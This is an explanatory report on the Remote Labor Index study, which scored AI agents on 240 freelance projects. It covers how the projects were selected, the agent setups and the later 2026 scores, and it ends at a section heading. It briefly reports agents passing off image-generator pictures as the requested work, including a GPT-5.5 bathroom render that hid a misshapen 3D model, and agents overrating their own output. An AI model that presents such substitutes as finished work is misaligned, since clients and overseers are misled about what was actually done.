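# The October 2025 Remote Labor Index study of AI agents on freelance projects

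## What the study tested and what the 2.5% means

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how much paid computer work artificial intelligence (AI) can finish on its own, using a set of 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models, sound effects and web games, and a human professional had already completed each one. The researchers gave six AI systems the same instructions and files the professional had received, and people then compared the results with the professional's work. Manus, the most successful of the six, did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of the projects. The best score rose to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable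 5.2* later gave a score of 41.3% for a newer model.

Most of the projects were small. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The projects mentioned in short accounts of the study, worth more than $10,000 and taking more than 100 hours, are at the top of the range. The most expensive cost $22,500 and the longest took 450 hours. A few projects of that size are enough to raise the averages to $632.60 and 28.9 hours.

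### The makers and their question

Each of the paper's 47 authors worked for one of the two organisations when they contributed. The five senior authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI.

By 2025, AI systems were improving quickly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems scored in a fixed way so that researchers can compare systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, and others test one practical skill, such as repairing software or finding something on a website. Despite many high scores, it was still unclear how much paid work these systems could do, and this was the starting point for the Remote Labor Index study. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the earlier tests as useful measures of isolated abilities that did not show how AI could affect the economy. For example, a system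 that answers questions about acoustics well may still produce a soundtrack that cuts out halfway through.

The researchers asked whether AI could complete a whole paid project to a standard that a client would pay for. Freelance work suited this question because much of the work on freelance platforms consists of self-contained projects with a price and a definite end. Most of the 240 projects came from people who work on Upwork, a website where clients hire independent workers for particular pieces of work.

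Each project has a written brief that tells the worker what to produce, and usually input files such as photographs, measurements or a voice recording. The worker hands over a deliverable, which may be a single picture or a folder of drawings, videos and source files. Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's, which serves as the human reference.

The six systems were AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a response. On its own, a model can write the code for a web game, but it can't run the game, look at the screen and correct what went wrong. The scaffold is the software around the model. It passes on the instructions, carries out the model's commands, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the work is done or the budget runs out. Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent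 are finished products with their own scaffolds. The researchers supplied the scaffold for the other four.

A score on the index therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold it runs in. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in one scaffold and 0.8% in another.

### One project from brief to verdict

One client wanted to change the stone in an engagement ring from an emerald cut, a rectangle with trimmed corners, to a marquise cut, a narrow shape with a point at each end. According to the Center for AI Safety's published summary of the brief, the worker received a reference photograph with a table of specifications and had to deliver an updated 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. A freelancer did the job, and that version became the human reference.

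An agent then received the same material. The standard instructions told agents to create only the deliverables in the brief and to ask no questions, so the agent had to resolve any doubt about the client's wishes from the files alone. According to Scale AI, one agent did not use the supplied ring and instead submitted two pictures from an image generator. The rings in those pictures did not match each other or the client's ring.

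Three human evaluators then judge the work independently, and the majority decides. Each reads the brief, compares the agent's files with the freelancer's work, and decides whether the agent has satisfied the brief as well as the freelancer did and whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The agent failed this project because its pictures looked amateurish and the client had asked for a modification of an existing ring but received something else.

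Agents were still failing the ring project in July 2026. Fable 5, the Anthropic model that led the ranking by then, produced a far better design. The Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional on close inspection because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. This standard is demanding but reasonable for jewellery.

Some projects were easier. One client wanted two playful Facebook advertisements for a Halloween sale, with the client's own recipe pictures, a slogan, the discount and a coupon code. The ones Manus delivered passed. An image generator can do most of that job in one step, whereas the ring project required carefully altering a particular object in three dimensions.

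### What the percentage counts

Mazeika and colleagues' main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the human reference and acceptable to a reasonable client. Manus had a rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The other five agents scored between 0.8% and 2.1%.

The 2.5% automation rate is a share of whole projects, not of the tasks within them. One brief, for an apartment redesign, requires three complete bathroom designs, each with several rendered views, and six alternative furniture layouts. It also requires plans for the lighting, toilet, electrical equipment and floor finishes, and a clean tracing of the official floor plan. An agent that traced the floor plan perfectly but botched the bathroom would get no credit. Agents may therefore have done much more than 2.5% of the component tasks correctly without raising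 the automation rate.

The 2.5% is a share of projects, not of working hours, so each project counts once whether it took the professional an afternoon or several months. Weighted by price, Manus's success rate is about 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. They had earned their human makers $1,720, out of $143,991 for the whole set.

The 2.5% is a share of the projects tested, not of jobs. A job is ongoing and involves talking to clients, working with colleagues and dealing with whatever comes up, and the study left out work that depends on client contact or a team. Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the projects are so well defined and self-contained.

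The selection of projects also worked against the agents in one respect. The researchers excluded content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many of those projects and that including them would reveal little. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, since projects that every agent can complete don't help to rank the agents. But it means that 2.5% is not an estimate of the share of all freelance projects that AI could complete in 2025. The figure would presumably have been higher with those categories included, but the paper provides no way to tell by how much.

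When cleaning the dataset, the researchers kept only projects whose human deliverable was good enough for a reasonable client to accept, so the professionals score 100% by construction. Real freelancers sometimes misunderstand a brief or hand in poor work, and the index does not measure how often. The gap between agents and the freelancers who answer a client's advertisement is therefore smaller than the gap between 2.5% and 100%.

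The agents also worked alone. Scale AI says this was the purpose, to see whether AI could act as the freelancer rather than help with parts of a project. No person corrected a draft, supplied a missing file or explained what the client meant. The index therefore doesn't measure the time a designer saves by using an image generator for a first sketch and then fixing the result by hand. A failed project may still contain material that a professional could have used.

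The 2.5% still describes what agents could do unaided on this collection of work in mid-2025, but it is badly out of date for agents at the end of 2026. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before publication, and a few in September. Later scores come from newer models, and the July 2026 scores also reflect more elaborate scaffolds and far more time for each project.

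### The makers' interests

Both organisations have an interest in the results. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to the companies that build AI, and a well-known test on which every model does badly is good advertising for both products. The Center for AI Safety does advocacy as well as research. In 2023 it organised a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and it now cites the index in its warnings about lost work, for instance in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*.

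*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, described Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's model Grok 4 tied for second place in the study with 2.1%. That is one project fewer than Manus and one more than GPT-5, so a couple of lenient or harsh verdicts could have changed the order.

None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and the two organisations' interests do not all favour the same result. When the index came out, Scale AI wrote that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. When the Center for AI Safety announced the July 2026 scores, it emphasised how quickly the automation of remote work was advancing. An organisation that wanted to alarm people about job losses would have been unlikely to choose 2.5% as its first figure.

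Mazeika and colleagues released ten of the projects and the code for the platform evaluators use to view the files. They kept the other 230 projects private so that AI companies could not train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. As a result, an independent group cannot repeat the whole measurement with its own judges. Scale AI's research division runs the evaluations, and developers who want a place on the leaderboard must apply to it.

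## Collecting and cleaning the 240 projects

Outsiders can inspect only ten of the 240 projects, so they know about the rest mostly from how the researchers chose them. The researchers selected categories of freelance work, hired people who did that work, bought their finished projects, and kept fewer than half of the projects they collected.

### Choosing the categories

The researchers began with Upwork's list of the kinds of work on its site, which had 12 main groups divided into 64 categories. The Design and Creative group, for instance, had nine categories, including Video & Animation and Branding & Logo Design. The researchers also considered O*NET, a widely used database of American occupations, but found it a poor fit. Its entries describe the continuing duties of employees, whereas a freelance client usually wants one particular thing made. The entries are also often as general as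 "Read materials to determine needed actions", which could apply to almost any office job.

The researchers then removed categories of work that did not suit the test. The work could not involve physical labour, and most jobs in a category had to have a definite end and be ones that a person could finish alone without talking to the client. These criteria ruled out tutoring and project management. The researchers also avoided work on a client's live services, such as testing a website, and work that involved scraping data from small websites or from sites that forbid bots.

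Evaluators had to be able to assess the result on the spot, which ruled out search engine optimisation, because its results take weeks or months to show. They also had to be able to open the result in a web browser, which ruled out desktop software. The researchers dropped most legal categories because the documents contain personal information. They also excluded content writing and related categories as too easy for AI.

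The paper's appendix lists 18 excluded categories, including customer service, recruiting, photography, mobile app development, digital marketing and three of the four writing categories. The researchers applied the "AI can already do this" test only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects that a model had solved. Removing every project that current models could solve would have guaranteed a score near zero.

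### Buying finished work

The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and started with about 550 projects, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each freelancer had at least 2,000 hours of work and $23,000 of earnings on the site, according to Brand and Burnham.

For each past project, freelancers supplied the client's instructions and accompanying files, the finished deliverable, and usually the price and the hours spent. The researchers paid an average of $41 per project. At that rate, all 550 would have cost about $22,500, the reported price of the most expensive project in the final set.

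Brand and Burnham thought the ten public projects looked reasonable, but pointed out that the low payment may have given freelancers too little reason to preserve the nuances of the original job. For example, a freelancer paid $41 to dig out a two-year-old commission may well leave out the email in which the client changed their mind about the colours.

The freelancers also had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work. This was necessary, but it presumably kept out many projects done under confidentiality agreements, which large companies use more than small ones do.

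The researchers added some projects from outside Upwork to cover less common kinds of work. They either bought these projects or got their authors' permission to link to them, and applied the same exclusions.

Clients had paid for most, but not all, of the projects in the final set. If a project had no sale price, the professional could estimate a fair price for remaking the work from scratch. Scale AI's description of the projects as "grounded in genuine economic transactions" is therefore true only of the majority.

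### Cleaning

The researchers kept 240 of the roughly 550 initial projects, or about 44%. They rejected projects with inadequate human deliverables and checked that each brief and its input files contained everything a worker would need. When a freelancer had sent a screenshot or a low-resolution picture, they asked for a better copy.

The researchers blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They rewrote every brief under the same three headings (work description, material provided and deliverables) but tried to stay close to the client's wording. They also extended the evaluators' viewer to accept more file formats. If the viewer could not open a file, they either converted it or dropped the project.

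Cleaning made the projects easier by fixing the missing files and contradictory instructions that freelancers spend part of a real job sorting out. A few of the cleaned briefs also differ from the ones the freelancers originally worked from. In some cases the freelancer's version had extra features that the cleaned brief left out, and the researchers added a note asking evaluators to ignore them. Fewer than 20 projects have notes of any kind.

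Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The first version gives both 43 and 45 as the number of eligible categories, but subtracting the 18 listed exclusions from 64 leaves 46. Its project counts by source total 247 instead of 240. The appendix also refers to 23 final categories but names only 22. As of July 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard page repeats the totals of 240 projects and 23 categories, but it doesn't resolve these discrepancies because it gives no figure for eligible categories and no breakdown by source. These look like bookkeeping errors. The scores depend on the 240 projects, and the paper gives that total consistently.

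### One project in full

For example, the apartment redesign mentioned earlier still required the designer, after cleaning,
to put a wall-hung toilet in a marked position, choose one of the six furniture layouts, and draw it up in detail.

The client supplied 12 files, including a floor plan from the property register, an enlarged plan of the bathroom, photographs of the site and a sheet of additional measurements. The floor plan identifies rooms only by number and area, so the brief has a key: room 25 is the bathroom, 26 the kitchen, 26a the living room, 26b the veranda, and so on. The sheet of measurements shows a door between the living room and the veranda, so the designer has to read the sheet together with the plan.

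The list of deliverables is longer than the description of the work:

| Part of the job | Files the client wanted |
|---|---|
| Three bathroom designs | For each design, at least three rendered pictures, including one from above, and a sheet of material samples; images of the wall finishes; the 3D model in an editable format and an exchange format |
| Six furniture layouts | A PDF floor plan for each, with the main dimensions in feet and inches; one technical drawing file containing all six |
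| Detailed plans for the chosen layout | Separate PDFs for the ceiling and lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical equipment and the floor finishes |
| Tracing of the official plan | A technical drawing file and a PDF, drawn to scale with walls, doors and windows aligned |

That comes to about thirty files, even if a single 3D file holds all three bathrooms. The files also have to be consistent. A window in the traced plan has to be in the same place in all six layouts, and every bathroom picture has to show the toilet where the client marked it. The official plan is in metres, but the client wanted feet and inches, so the designer also has to convert the dimensions.

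The brief specifies exact file formats and picture sizes but not style, colours or budget. A designer who met the client would probably ask about those first. Here the freelancer and the agent must each make acceptable design choices without that guidance.

The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the job, which Brand and Burnham note was the most expensive of the ten public projects. The Center for AI Safety reported that agents were still failing it in July 2026.

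### Prices and hours

The mean price is more than three times the median of $200, and the mean time is two and a half times the median of 11.5 hours. Both prices and times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a job at four times the median price is about as common as one at a quarter of it.

The gap between the mean and the median shows how wide the spread is. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For prices that ratio is 3.16, so σ is about 1.5, and roughly two thirds of the projects would cost between $44 and $910. The same calculation for time gives a range of 3 to 45 hours. The real data only approximate a log-normal distribution, partly because freelancers round their figures, but these ranges describe an ordinary project better than either average does.

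The largest project is worth $22,500, almost 16% of the set's total value of $143,991. Without it, the mean price would fall to about $535. An agent's earnings on the index therefore depend heavily on a few expensive projects.

Prices are available for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. The total of $143,991 evidently leaves out the projects without a price, since dividing it by the mean price gives about 228 projects, which is 95% of 240.

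The professionals reported all these figures themselves. When someone gave a range, the researchers took the midpoint. They did not adjust old prices for inflation, so the same work would cost somewhat more today, although most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old.

Projects with longer reported times tended to have higher prices, with a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of the two. Brand and Burnham take this as a sign that the reported times are fairly realistic, but it is weak evidence because the same person supplied both numbers. If freelancers worked out a "fair price" by multiplying remembered hours by an hourly rate, time and price would correlate strongly even if the hours were wrong.

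Among the public projects, the set of earbud animations took a reported 60 hours, and an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a particular group of instruments took 30. Brand and Burnham attribute these long times mostly to fiddly details. They also point out that longer projects are not necessarily more valuable, since two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more than the average project in the index. AI agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

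### The ten public projects

The ten published projects are in the Center for AI Safety's *rli-public-set*, which anyone can download. Each has a folder with the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. Researchers can use them to see what the test involves or to try out an agent, but ten projects are too few to measure an automation rate of a few per cent. An agent with a true rate of 2.5% would fail all ten about three times out of four.

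Publishing ten of the projects also means that later models may have trained on both the briefs and the answers. Scale AI writes that it avoids this by using only the 230 private projects for its leaderboard scores, but the scores seem to include the ten public ones. Scores of 6.25% and 8.33% correspond to 15 and 20 projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives either figure.

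If they do, a model that had memorised all ten could gain at most 4.2 percentage points. The six original agents did their work before the release, so memorisation could only affect later agents.

The private projects are not completely secret either, because they began as real commissions and some of the finished work is online, where an agent with web access might find it. The researchers block the web addresses they know about. Brand and Burnham warn that archives and other websites may hold copies, although they expect the overall effect to be small.

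### How the exclusions change the score

Excluding content writing probably lowered the score, but excluding work that needs client contact or a team probably raised it, since an agent that cannot ask questions would fail most such jobs.

These effects do not cancel out when the score is close to zero. Suppose that the researchers had added 60 writing projects and that Manus had completed half of them. Suppose, separately, that they had added 60 projects requiring long discussions with a client and that Manus had completed none. The numbers are invented, apart from the first row:

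| Projects in the test | Completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original 240 | 6 | 2.5% |
| With 60 writing projects | 36 of 300 | 12% |
| With 60 client-contact projects | 6 of 300 | 2% |
| With both | 36 of 360 | 10% |

If the added category makes up a share *w* of the enlarged set, the new rate is the weighted average (1 − *w*) × the old rate + *w* × the rate on the added category. Because the old rate is only 2.5%, adding impossible work can lower it by at most 2.5 points, while adding easy work can multiply it several times.

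Writing may have been harder for agents in 2025 than its exclusion implies. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 322 real Upwork jobs. The team, who work for Upwork, chose nearly the opposite categories from the Remote Labor Index, including writing and leaving out Design and Creative. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51% of 43 writing jobs without human help. The same agent completed 14% with GPT-5 and 4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

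The 60 added writing projects in the example would bring the score to about 12% at the 51% rate and to a little under 5% at the 14% rate. The effect of excluding such projects therefore depends heavily on which agent did the writing.

These rates are only a rough guide to how agents would have done on writing projects in the index. Yi and colleagues deliberately chose simple, well-defined jobs. Their judges used a checklist, and an agent passed if it met every item marked critical or important. The judging took little account of polish and taste, which a real client cares about. The agents were very basic and had no web access. The simple jobs and the checklist would tend to raise the rates, while the basic agents would tend to lower them.

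The results for other categories show how much the choice of jobs matters. Claude Sonnet 4 also completed 56% of the *UpBench* jobs in engineering and architecture, a category that includes the apartment project's field. Evidently, one can't tell much about a job's difficulty from its category without also knowing its size and the standard by which the work is judged. The agents might well have failed some content-writing projects too, if those were as large and exacting as the apartment redesign.

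Evaluators had to be able to view every deliverable in a browser. Brand and Burnham think this requirement is why the index leans towards video, design and other multimedia work. The researchers introduced it for practical reasons, but it probably lowered the AI models' scores, because the models were generally weaker at multimedia work than at text.

### Does the set resemble the market?

When Scale AI launched the index, it described freelance projects as "a true distribution of complete, self-contained, economically valuable tasks". That could mean that the projects are typical in size or that the mix of work is typical, and there is better evidence that the sizes are typical.

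To see how large Upwork projects usually are, the researchers randomly sampled 60 freelancers and recorded the hours and earnings for 275 of their completed jobs. The comparison is sensible because it uses actual jobs, but the sample is small, and jobs from the same freelancer tend to be alike, so it provides less information than 275 independent jobs would.

The researchers had a language model sort the briefs in the index into software, research and writing, or everything else. To estimate the mix of work on Upwork, they had it sort the names of Upwork's categories the same way. Each category counted once, however many jobs clients posted under it, so Web Development had the same weight as Public Law. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that actual jobs lean more towards software.

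A field's share of Upwork's categories could differ considerably from its share of actual postings. *Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021) attributes 43% of all projects on the main freelance websites, including Upwork, to software development and technology. Only 12 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 19%, belong to its group for web, mobile and software development. Adding the groups for data science and for IT and networking brings the share to 33%, still well short of 43%.

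The comparison is imperfect because the 43% covers 11 websites, some in Spanish or Russian, and dates from before the current generation of AI, which may since have changed what clients ask for. Stephany and colleagues also found that creative and multimedia work came second in demand, so the index's emphasis on it has some basis. But software was already the largest category, and its share had been growing since 2017.

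The agents would probably have scored higher on a set with more software projects. In *UpBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 did best in web and software development, completing 68% of the jobs. The index contains some software work, but the criteria excluded desktop and mobile apps, and several of the remaining projects are games, where graphics and the feel of play matter as much as the code.

The main problem with the 240 projects is how the researchers chose them, not how many there are. They chose the categories first and then took what freelancers in those categories were willing and able to sell, rather than sampling at random. Upwork draws on more than a million job postings a year for its hiring reports. A random sample of 240 of those postings would estimate any category's share to within about six percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

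In principle, someone could correct for this by calculating a success rate for each category and weighting it by the number of jobs on the market, but the 2025 results include too few successes for that. Manus completed six projects in a set that covers 23 categories, so its success rate would be zero in at least 17 of them.

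## Giving the projects to the agents

The conditions an agent works under partly determine how many projects it completes. In 2025 the researchers gave each agent one attempt at each project, at an average cost of $2.34, and nobody answered its questions or sent work back for changes. In July 2026 they allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project, and a second agent criticised the work before people judged it.

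### The scaffolds of 2025

Manus and ChatGPT agent were finished products, so the researchers could use them much as a customer would, adding only the standard instructions and a list of acceptable file formats. The scores show what a buyer would have received. But the researchers did not control the model or tools inside each product, and its maker can change them at any time. Scale AI's leaderboard now lists three versions of Manus, with scores of 2.5%, 2.5% and 2.92%.

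Manus got the highest score, although Mazeika and colleagues generated most of its deliverables in June 2025, before the release of GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. A good scaffold may have made up for an older model, but Manus led the two newer models by only a project or two.

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, a command-line scaffold in which the model runs commands and writes code and files. The researchers used OpenHands for models that could not operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Google had a computer-use version of Gemini 2.5, but it performed poorly in the researchers' environment because Google had tuned it only for web browsers.

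Sonnet 4.5 ran in Scale AI's own computer-use scaffold, on a remote Linux desktop. The scaffold sent the model a screenshot, carried out the click or keystroke the model chose, and then sent a new screenshot. The model could also type commands and edit files directly. This setup should suit the index, since an agent that can see the screen can open a 3D model or play a game to check it, but working through menus takes many separate steps. GPT-5 ran in both OpenHands and the computer-use scaffold.

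### Instructions and tools

The standard prompt limited agents to the deliverables in the brief, banned questions, and required them to finish by sending a download link to a zip file. The researchers also gave agents a list of the file formats that the evaluators' viewer could open, including PDFs, spreadsheets, MIDI music files, architectural models and web games. The list prevented some failures caused only by files the evaluators couldn't open. It gave agents a small advantage over the freelancers, who had no such list, but it could also have led an agent to avoid the format best suited to the job.

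In OpenHands, agents could call on separate AI models to make pictures (gpt-image-1), speech (tts-1) and video (a preview of Google's Veo 3). The researchers told them to use these tools whenever a project needed them. Supplying a speech tool made sense because a language model can't produce a voice-over by itself. But the tools' flaws also carried over into the agents' work. Brand and Burnham point out that Veo often got written text wrong and that the prompt strongly encouraged agents to use it. For a flat-design advertisement with bold lettering, like the tree-care video in the set, an agent might have done better to write code that animates the shapes.

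It is unclear whether the computer-use agents had these generators too. Scale AI's leaderboard page lists them for all agents, but the paper's appendix lists them only for OpenHands. It describes the computer-use agent's tools as screen control, a file editor and a command line.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 extra help. They told it to take screenshots of its files, inspect them for quality and check its code for errors. They also let it use more than a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Early users of the model had recommended such settings. Tuning the setup for Sonnet 4.5 gives a better idea of what it can do, but makes the comparison with the other models less even.

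The computer-use prompt also contained several lines on what to do if the input folder was missing or the system failed to save a file. These faults had presumably come up in testing. An agent that ran into them spent part of its session fixing them instead of working on the project.

### One hour and $2.34

The computer-use agent had one hour per project by default. Mazeika and colleagues mention the limit only for that scaffold, but Brand and Burnham say it also applied to OpenHands.

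An hour is enough to write a small website or edit a sound file, but it is very little for animation, because the computer has to render every frame. A one-minute film at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, and at ten seconds per frame the rendering alone takes four hours. The agent would have to simplify the scene, make a shorter film or use a video generator. The limit kept the test quick, but it probably lowered scores on 3D and video projects, which are a large part of the index.

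The spending limit was less restrictive. Scale AI set it at $30 per project, and no deliverable cost more than that. At the average of $2.34, an agent's attempts at all 240 projects would cost about $560. Since the average was less than a tenth of the limit, most agents must have stopped because they treated the work as finished or ran out of time, so a higher spending limit alone would have changed little.

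### GPT-5 in two scaffolds

GPT-5 was the only model the researchers ran in two scaffolds. It completed four projects (1.7%) with the command-line scaffold and two (0.8%) with the computer-use scaffold. Freelancers had originally earned $1,180 for the four projects and $858 for the two.

Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a computer-use environment. They may have been right, but a difference of two projects is weak evidence. The Elo scores, which also count failed work, were almost equal at 436.7 and 431.6. On a scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a gap of 5.1 points means evaluators would prefer the command-line version about 50.7% of the time. If only the OpenHands version had the picture, speech and video generators, the comparison also can't separate the effect of those tools from the effect of the environment.

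The researchers used the better of the two results in their main table. Scale AI's leaderboard also shows each agent's best performance in any environment. This is reasonable for a test of what a model can do at its best, but picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result a little. If GPT-5's true rate were three projects in 240 in both scaffolds, the better of the two runs would still average up to about four successes by chance, which is the number the researchers reported.

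### Did the setup hold the agents back?

Brand and Burnham think the first evaluations "likely under-elicited models", meaning the agents could have done more under better conditions. Besides the hour, they criticise the environments for having few relevant programs installed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

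Scaffolds have made a large difference on other tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in a minimal scaffold that was the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that kept its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

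On *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of reproducing scientific papers, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in the testers' scaffold. Part of that gain came from correcting grading errors.

Later evidence also suggests that the first setup was not the main reason the agents failed. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. Under those conditions, Opus 4.5, a newer model than any in the original study, completed only 3.75% of the projects. The one-hour limit and the missing programs therefore probably explain a few of the 2025 agents' failures at most. This doesn't rule out larger gains from a different scaffold, because the two organizations made these changes to their own.

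### The July 2026 setup

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score, one comparing models under identical conditions and one measuring how well each model does with the features its maker designed for it. For the July 2026 evaluations, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in the strongest publicly available scaffold from the model's own maker. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, both of which programmers use for everyday work. The researchers added a tool for operating programs on screen.

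| Condition | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; OpenHands; Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Claude Code for Anthropic models; Codex CLI for OpenAI models |
| Control of the screen | Not in OpenHands | Yes |
| Software | Few relevant programs in the makers' own scaffolds | Over 30 professional programs |
| Time per project | One hour by default for the computer-use agent | Up to 24 hours |
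| Graphics processor | None specified | One Nvidia A100 where needed |
| Checking | By the agent itself | By a separate critic agent |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Contact with a client | None | None |

The companies' own scaffolds are closer to what people use at work, and using them means the researchers don't have to build one that may suit some models better than others. However, a difference between an Anthropic score and an OpenAI score may come from the scaffold. Older and newer scores on the leaderboard are also hard to compare, because they come from different setups and few entries name the scaffold. Since the models and the conditions changed together, the July 2026 scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

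The new desktop had programs for every field in the index, including Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. The programs the Center for AI Safety names are free and run on Linux, so an agent could still be at a disadvantage against a freelancer who used Photoshop. But it no longer had to find and install basic programs during its session.

The 24-hour limit and the A100, a powerful data-centre processor, make long renders possible. A day is a fair amount of time for work that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, probably spread over several days. The processor may be faster than what many freelancers own, but clients don't care which machine rendered the finished film.

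The researchers also set each model to a high reasoning effort, so that it would reason longer before acting. Two earlier results give little sign that such settings matter much by themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% in a run labelled "medium" and 2.08% in one labelled "default", a difference of one project.

The Center for AI Safety set the spending limits so that agents would not reach them on too many projects. Fable 5 had three times the usual $50 limit because Anthropic charges more per token for it, and it would have had to stop earlier with the usual amount. The higher limit is fair if the aim is to find out what the model can do, but it means that Fable 5 did not achieve its lead over the other models at equal cost.

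These limits are high compared with some of the human prices. If prices follow the log-normal curve described earlier, freelancers did roughly two fifths of the projects for less than $150 each. Fable 5 could have spent more on a project than the freelancer charged and still have counted as a success, because the automation rate doesn't include cost.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The first published score of 16.1% was therefore based on those 218 projects, of which Fable 5 completed 35. The later score of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

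### The worker-critic loop

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their own work and rarely reviewed it critically, so it added a second agent as a critic. The first agent, the worker, produces a deliverable. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client might. The worker then revises it, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves the work or the money runs out.

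Research on other tasks helps explain why this might work. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 paper, examines how single agents divide their effort.

According to the paper, checking made up at most 14% of an agent's output, and most of it came near the end, when little time was left to fix anything. Agents that checked more also succeeded more often, but checking may not be the cause, since an agent that is doing well may have more to check.

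*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests this more directly, mostly on programming work ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Asking an agent to recheck its own work brought limited gains for the extra cost. A separate critic did better, and raised total costs by 13% to 25% on one set of tasks and by 4% or less on another. In one case, an agent rewrote an old business program, and the new version passed all of the agent's own checks. The critic showed that it failed on a case the agent had overlooked, and the agent fixed the fault. Using four critics instead of one added 3.1 percentage points and cost a third more. This evidence suggests that the 2025 instruction to Sonnet 4.5 to inspect its own files was a weak substitute for a critic.

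More review can also do harm. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), a reviewer caught a capitalization mistake on one task, but on another the extra checking broke a working virtual machine.

A critic has a harder job on the Remote Labor Index than on most programming tasks. It can run a program and identify the exact input that makes it fail, but it has no such test for whether a ring looks professionally made. The critic also has to operate the same design software as the worker, which current agents do poorly. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Either the critic missed the substitution or the worker never corrected it.

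The Center for AI Safety writes that the loop improves results in practice, but it has not published scores with and without the loop. The loop does not seem to give agents an unfair advantage, since the critic works from the brief and a freelancer can also ask a colleague to look over a draft. However, the score measures two agents working together, so someone who uses the same model without a critic would probably get somewhat worse work.

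### No questions and no revisions

Agents were not allowed to ask questions because no client was available to answer, and an agent that stopped to ask would have delivered nothing. The ban also keeps the test equal, because a helpful answer to one agent would have given it an advantage over the others.

The ban probably lowers the scores, though perhaps not by much. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the missing information they asked for, their success rates would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by about 8 when background information was missing. The cleaned briefs in the index should have fewer such gaps. The remaining gaps mostly concern the client's taste, which the evaluators did not know either.

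The lack of revisions may matter more. A freelancer often sends a draft and changes it after hearing what the client dislikes. Some of the human references presumably include such changes, and in those cases an agent's only submission is compared with a freelancer's second or third version.

Yi and colleagues measured how much one round of comments can help agents on simpler Upwork jobs. Experienced freelancers marked each requirement as met or not and explained why, and the agent then tried again. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 19.6% to 33.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 19.9% to 32.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 39.8% to 51.2%. The agents passed between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs they retried.

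If agents could fix failed projects in the index at the same rate, Manus's score would have risen from 2.5% to between 20% and 25%. That seems unlikely, because Yi and colleagues chose small, well-defined jobs, and their reviewers told the agent which requirements it had missed in more detail than most clients would. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the agents' work on the index often had glaring errors. A client's comments can help an agent fix an omission, such as a missing spreadsheet column, but they won't give it a skill it lacks, such as modeling a ring.

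## Judging whether a client would accept the work

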